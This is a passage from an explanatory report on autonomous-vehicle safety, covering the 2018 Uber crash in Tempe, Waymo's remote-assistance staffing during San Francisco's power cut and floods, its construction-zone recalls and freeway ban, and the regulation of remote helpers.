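In Tempe, the suppression began 1.2 seconds before impact and ended 0.2 seconds before. The car hit the woman at 39 miles an hour. When the suppression began, the car was about 22 metres from her, travelling at 43 miles an hour. By a rough calculation, stopping from that speed takes about 27 metres at 7 metres per second squared, even if the brakes reach full force instantly, so the software could no longer have prevented a collision by braking within its limits.

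| Response at 1.2 seconds before impact | Approximate speed at impact |
|---|---|
| What happened | 39 miles an hour |
| Brake at once, with braking building up at Uber's original limit | 35 miles an hour |
| Brake at once, with the faster build-up that Uber later allowed | 23 miles an hour |

Removing the one-second delay would not have been enough on its own, because the other limit kept the brakes from engaging quickly. Both mattered less than the four seconds in which the software tracked the woman without predicting that she would cross. Waiting for confirmation is a sensible way to handle false alarms when an object is far away, but here the wait began when the car had almost reached her.

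The NTSB accepted that a short suppression might be reasonable in an experimental system expected to make mistakes. But it criticised Uber for combining suppression with a decision not to brake hard when braking could only soften an impact. It also criticised Uber for switching off the Volvo's built-in emergency braking during automated driving without fully replacing it. Uber had switched it off because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brake unit could not choose between conflicting commands.

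Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movement with its own system switched on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles an hour in the other three. In some runs, slowing the car would have given her time to get out of the way. The simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly, so the real system might have done worse.

### The operator as the fallback

During the suppression, Uber relied on the operator to notice the danger and take over, but the software did not alert her when the suppression began. The first alert came about 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator had been looking down for five of the last six seconds and was streaming a television show on a phone. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman.

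The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators among the contributing factors. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start responding in time to prevent the crash.

The NTSB reviewed research that found people detect automation failures less reliably as the failures become rarer. Axelsson worried about the opposite problem, that people ignore an alarm that sounds too often. A person can therefore be a poor fallback for a fairly good system as well as a bad one. The Tempe operator had driven the route 73 times in automated mode. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of people in each car from two to one.

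### What Uber changed

Uber made several changes before it resumed public tests in December 2018:

- The software keeps an object's earlier positions when its label changes.
- It treats crossing away from a crosswalk as a possible goal for pedestrians.
- It no longer suppresses braking in an emergency, and it brakes hard even if this can only reduce the severity of a crash.
- Volvo's emergency braking stays on.
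- Two people ride in each car, and a camera sounds a chime if the one in the driver's seat looks away for several seconds.

The first change makes the software use the evidence it had already gathered over time. Uber simulated the crash and found that the new software would have identified the pedestrian 88 metres away and begun braking more than four seconds before the original impact. This was the company's own simulation of an event it already knew about, so it doesn't show how the software would handle a different kind of crossing.

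Uber also reported no increase in false hard braking after it removed the suppression, but it was then testing on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 miles an hour. At that speed, a car braking at 7 metres per second squared stops in about 9 metres, compared with 29 metres at 45 miles an hour, so the software could wait for better evidence before braking. The low number of false alarms may not hold on faster roads.

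### Robotaxis that ask for help

Waymo's robotaxis normally have no operator on board. In a confusing situation, the driving software can send a remote assistance agent a request for information or confirmation. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that these agents work in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines. According to Waymo, they give advice and do not drive the cars. Only a US-based team that handles crashes and safety incidents can move a stopped vehicle.

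Unlike in Uber's arrangement, the agent does not have to watch an uneventful drive and notice a failure, because the car sends a request, but the car may have to wait for an answer. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says that about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one agent for every 43 cars. At 400,000 rides a week, that is less than two minutes of an agent's time per ride, so the service depends on most rides needing little or no help.

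### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut turned off traffic lights across San Francisco. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reports that the cut affected 130,000 customers at one point, and describes videos of Waymo cars stopped in the middle of streets with their hazard lights flashing.

Three days later, Waymo explained in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask for confirmation before they cross. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the outage. So many requests for confirmation arrived at once that they created a backlog, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion. Waymo eventually paused the service, told the cars to pull over and returned them to their depots in waves.

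The number of requests that arrived at the same time and the agents' other work probably mattered more than the total amount of work. If every one of the 7,000 crossings had taken one minute of an agent's time, 70 agents with nothing else to do could have finished the work, about 117 hours in all, in under two hours. The real total may have been much lower, since Waymo says that its cars ask only occasionally, though the 7,000 leaves out cars that stopped and did not cross. The figure of 70 agents dates from two months later.

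### How a shared cause overloads a help line

An illustration with invented request rates shows how this can happen. Take a fleet of 3,000 cars and 70 agents. Suppose each car asks for help once an hour on average, at a moment unrelated to the other cars' requests, and each request takes an agent one minute. The average number of requests open at once is

m = 3,000 × 1/60 = 50.

When requests are independent, the number open at any moment has a standard deviation of about √m, which is 7 here. Seventy is nearly three standard deviations above the average, so a help line with 70 agents would have more open requests than agents only about 0.3% of the time and would look comfortably staffed on almost any day.

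Now suppose the power fails in a city with 400 of the cars. The other 2,600 still send about 43 requests a minute, which leaves enough staff to answer 27 requests a minute from the 400. Each of the 400 can then get an answer only about once every 15 minutes, and the queue grows if they need help more often than that. If each would normally send a request every five minutes, it spends about 10 of every 15 minutes waiting, and other cars start to block the street behind it.

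The company would need about 155 agents, more than twice as many, to keep the queue as short as on an ordinary day, and most of the extra agents would usually be idle. The calculation also assumes that requests take no longer to answer. In a real power cut, an agent may need more time to judge a crowded junction, and cars stuck behind other cars may send further requests.

Stanford's Center for Internet and Society notes that some robotaxis were blocking others, so clearing the jam could require moving particular cars first. Remote assistance that treats each car as a separate case may struggle to move them in the right order.

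Chow's rule has a similar limitation, because it assigns every refusal the same penalty, d. One robotaxi that waits 20 seconds at a dark traffic light causes a minor delay. When a hundred nearby cars do the same, each one takes up agents' time and road space that the others need. Each refusal therefore causes more delay as more cars refuse, and a threshold that works for a single car can be too cautious for a fleet.

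A shared cause can also be easier to deal with than hundreds of unrelated ones, because one piece of information may resolve many requests for help. Waymo began sending its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". It also said it was refining its confirmation rules, adopted as a precaution during early deployment, to suit its current scale. But an error in the shared information, or an overly permissive rule, would affect every car at once.

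### Flooded streets

In April 2026, an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph speed limit came to a flooded stretch that it could not safely cross. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the car detected water that might be too deep but carried on at reduced speed, so the failure was in its response rather than its detection.

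Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. While it developed a permanent fix, it used weather controls and map changes to keep the cars off fast roads when flooding was likely. This is a conditions check like the one in the runway study, except that Waymo applied it before the car reached the hazard. The car does not have to judge the depth of the water, but it may also be kept off roads that turn out to be dry.

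On 18 November 2026, heavy rain flooded streets in San Francisco. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) describes a robotaxi that stopped in front of water spouting from manholes and blocked one of the few passable lanes. Several others reportedly stalled on the same street. A passenger elsewhere in the city said that their car had pulled over at least 10 times in a 90-minute journey and that they could no longer reach Waymo's support line. The passenger guessed that too many people were calling. Waymo has not confirmed this, and the staff who answer passengers may not be the ones who answer the cars' requests for help.

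Driving on would not always have been safer. The same morning, firefighters rescued two people stranded in their cars by floodwater elsewhere in the city. Stopping before deep water is sensible, but a car also needs a way to leave the lane afterwards. If it stops for shallow water too and has nowhere to turn, it can block drivers who could have got through.

Waymo paused its Bay Area service at about 11 a.m., according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service* (2026). The company said it had followed the forecast and already reduced the number of cars on the road. The following week it acted earlier, pausing rides from 23 November because of storms forecast for Thanksgiving, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). Pausing the whole service avoids a rush of requests and stops cars from blocking flooded streets, but it leaves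 every passenger without a ride, including those on dry roads.

### Driving into closed roads

In the same year, Waymo's cars repeatedly entered motorway lanes closed for construction. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 cases. Six cars drove past closed-ramp signs in Phoenix, one on 11 April and five on 19 April. On 18 May, seven more drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area.

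Waymo decided in June to recall 3,871 vehicles. According to its filing, the cars failed to recognise a construction zone, wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards, or both. The filing does not show how often each happened. A better detector would help with the first failure, but not necessarily with the second.

The cars run similar software, so a layout of cones that confuses one is likely to confuse the next. Seven entries in one day are therefore much less surprising than seven independent mistakes would be. For the same reason, the company could use the first car's error to steer the rest of the fleet away from the site.

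The updated software recognises construction zones better and gives them higher priority. It also slows the car when signs suggest it may be in one, a mild early response of the kind that could have helped in Tempe. Waymo also made it easier for remote agents to assist a car that had entered a closure. The company resumed motorway driving on 25 June, and all the affected cars had the new software by 29 June.

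After the fix, three Waymo cars still entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes how another tried the next day to pass police vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. An officer had to swerve in front of the car to make it slow down.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the department cited repeated entries into construction zones despite earlier corrective measures. Waymo said the Route 101 incident caused no injuries or collisions, and it also paused driverless freeway trips in its other markets.

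These incidents have to be weighed against a large amount of uneventful driving. Potter reports Waymo's figures of 82% fewer injury crashes and 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. A low crash rate is strong evidence about harm to people in or near the cars, but it does not measure blocked streets or entries into closed lanes when nobody was in the way.

Within eight days in November, Waymo lost access to California's freeways because its cars had kept driving when they should have stopped, and then paused its Bay Area service as its cars stood in flooded streets. Changing a single threshold for caution would not solve both problems, because a lower threshold might keep more cars out of closed lanes but would also produce more stops and requests for help. Better recognition of construction zones would help with the first problem. The second requires safe places to stop and a quick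 way to get cars moving again.

### What companies disclose and what regulators require

Waymo's account of the power cut omits the number of requests, the number of agents on duty and the length of the delays, so outsiders cannot tell whether the help line was understaffed or the cars were requesting confirmation they didn't need. A yearly average waiting time would not answer this, because it could be very short even if cars waited 10 minutes during a city-wide emergency.

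US Senator Ed Markey asked seven companies 14 questions about remote assistance in February 2026. Senator Markey's office (2026) reported that latency between cars and remote staff varied by company, and that each company decided for itself how much was safe. Latency is only the time a signal takes to travel, so a company could meet a strict latency limit and still have long delays if cars had to queue for an agent, which was the problem during the power cut.

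All seven companies told Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice from remote staff. Markey's office said an NTSB investigation of an incident involving a Waymo cast doubt on this. If a car can act on bad advice, asking remote staff for confirmation can introduce errors as well as catch them, particularly when they are rushing through a backlog.

In the spring of 2026, federal rules still lagged behind the use of robotaxis. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes Senator Markey's concerns about safety, national security and privacy, including the use of staff overseas. Markey planned a bill to set standards for latency, reporting, and the location and qualifications of remote staff. The recall system applies to driving software, but a recall comes only after a company or regulator has identified a defect. The system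 led Waymo to change its software and restrict where its cars could drive, but it did not set a general limit on how long a robotaxi may block a road while waiting for help.

Arizona's requirement that driverless cars be able to stop safely was weak at the time of the Tempe crash. According to the NTSB report, an order the governor issued on 1 March 2018 required companies testing cars with nobody inside to state that the cars could reach a "minimal risk condition", meaning a reasonably safe state such as a complete stop, if the driving system failed. Companies had to file this statement within 60 days of starting tests, and the state had no process for verifying it. Uber did not have to file one because its cars carried an operator.

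California's freeway restriction is more demanding because Waymo must show that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards before it can return. Potter reports that the state has given no timeline for its review.

Demonstrations of this kind usually involve one car and one hazard at a time, so they would not reveal an overloaded help line. After the power cut, Philip Koopman, an autonomous vehicle specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, said in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should require proof that robotaxis can cope with an earthquake. An earthquake could cut the power, damage roads and disrupt the phone network at once, and many cars might then need help when they were least able to request it.
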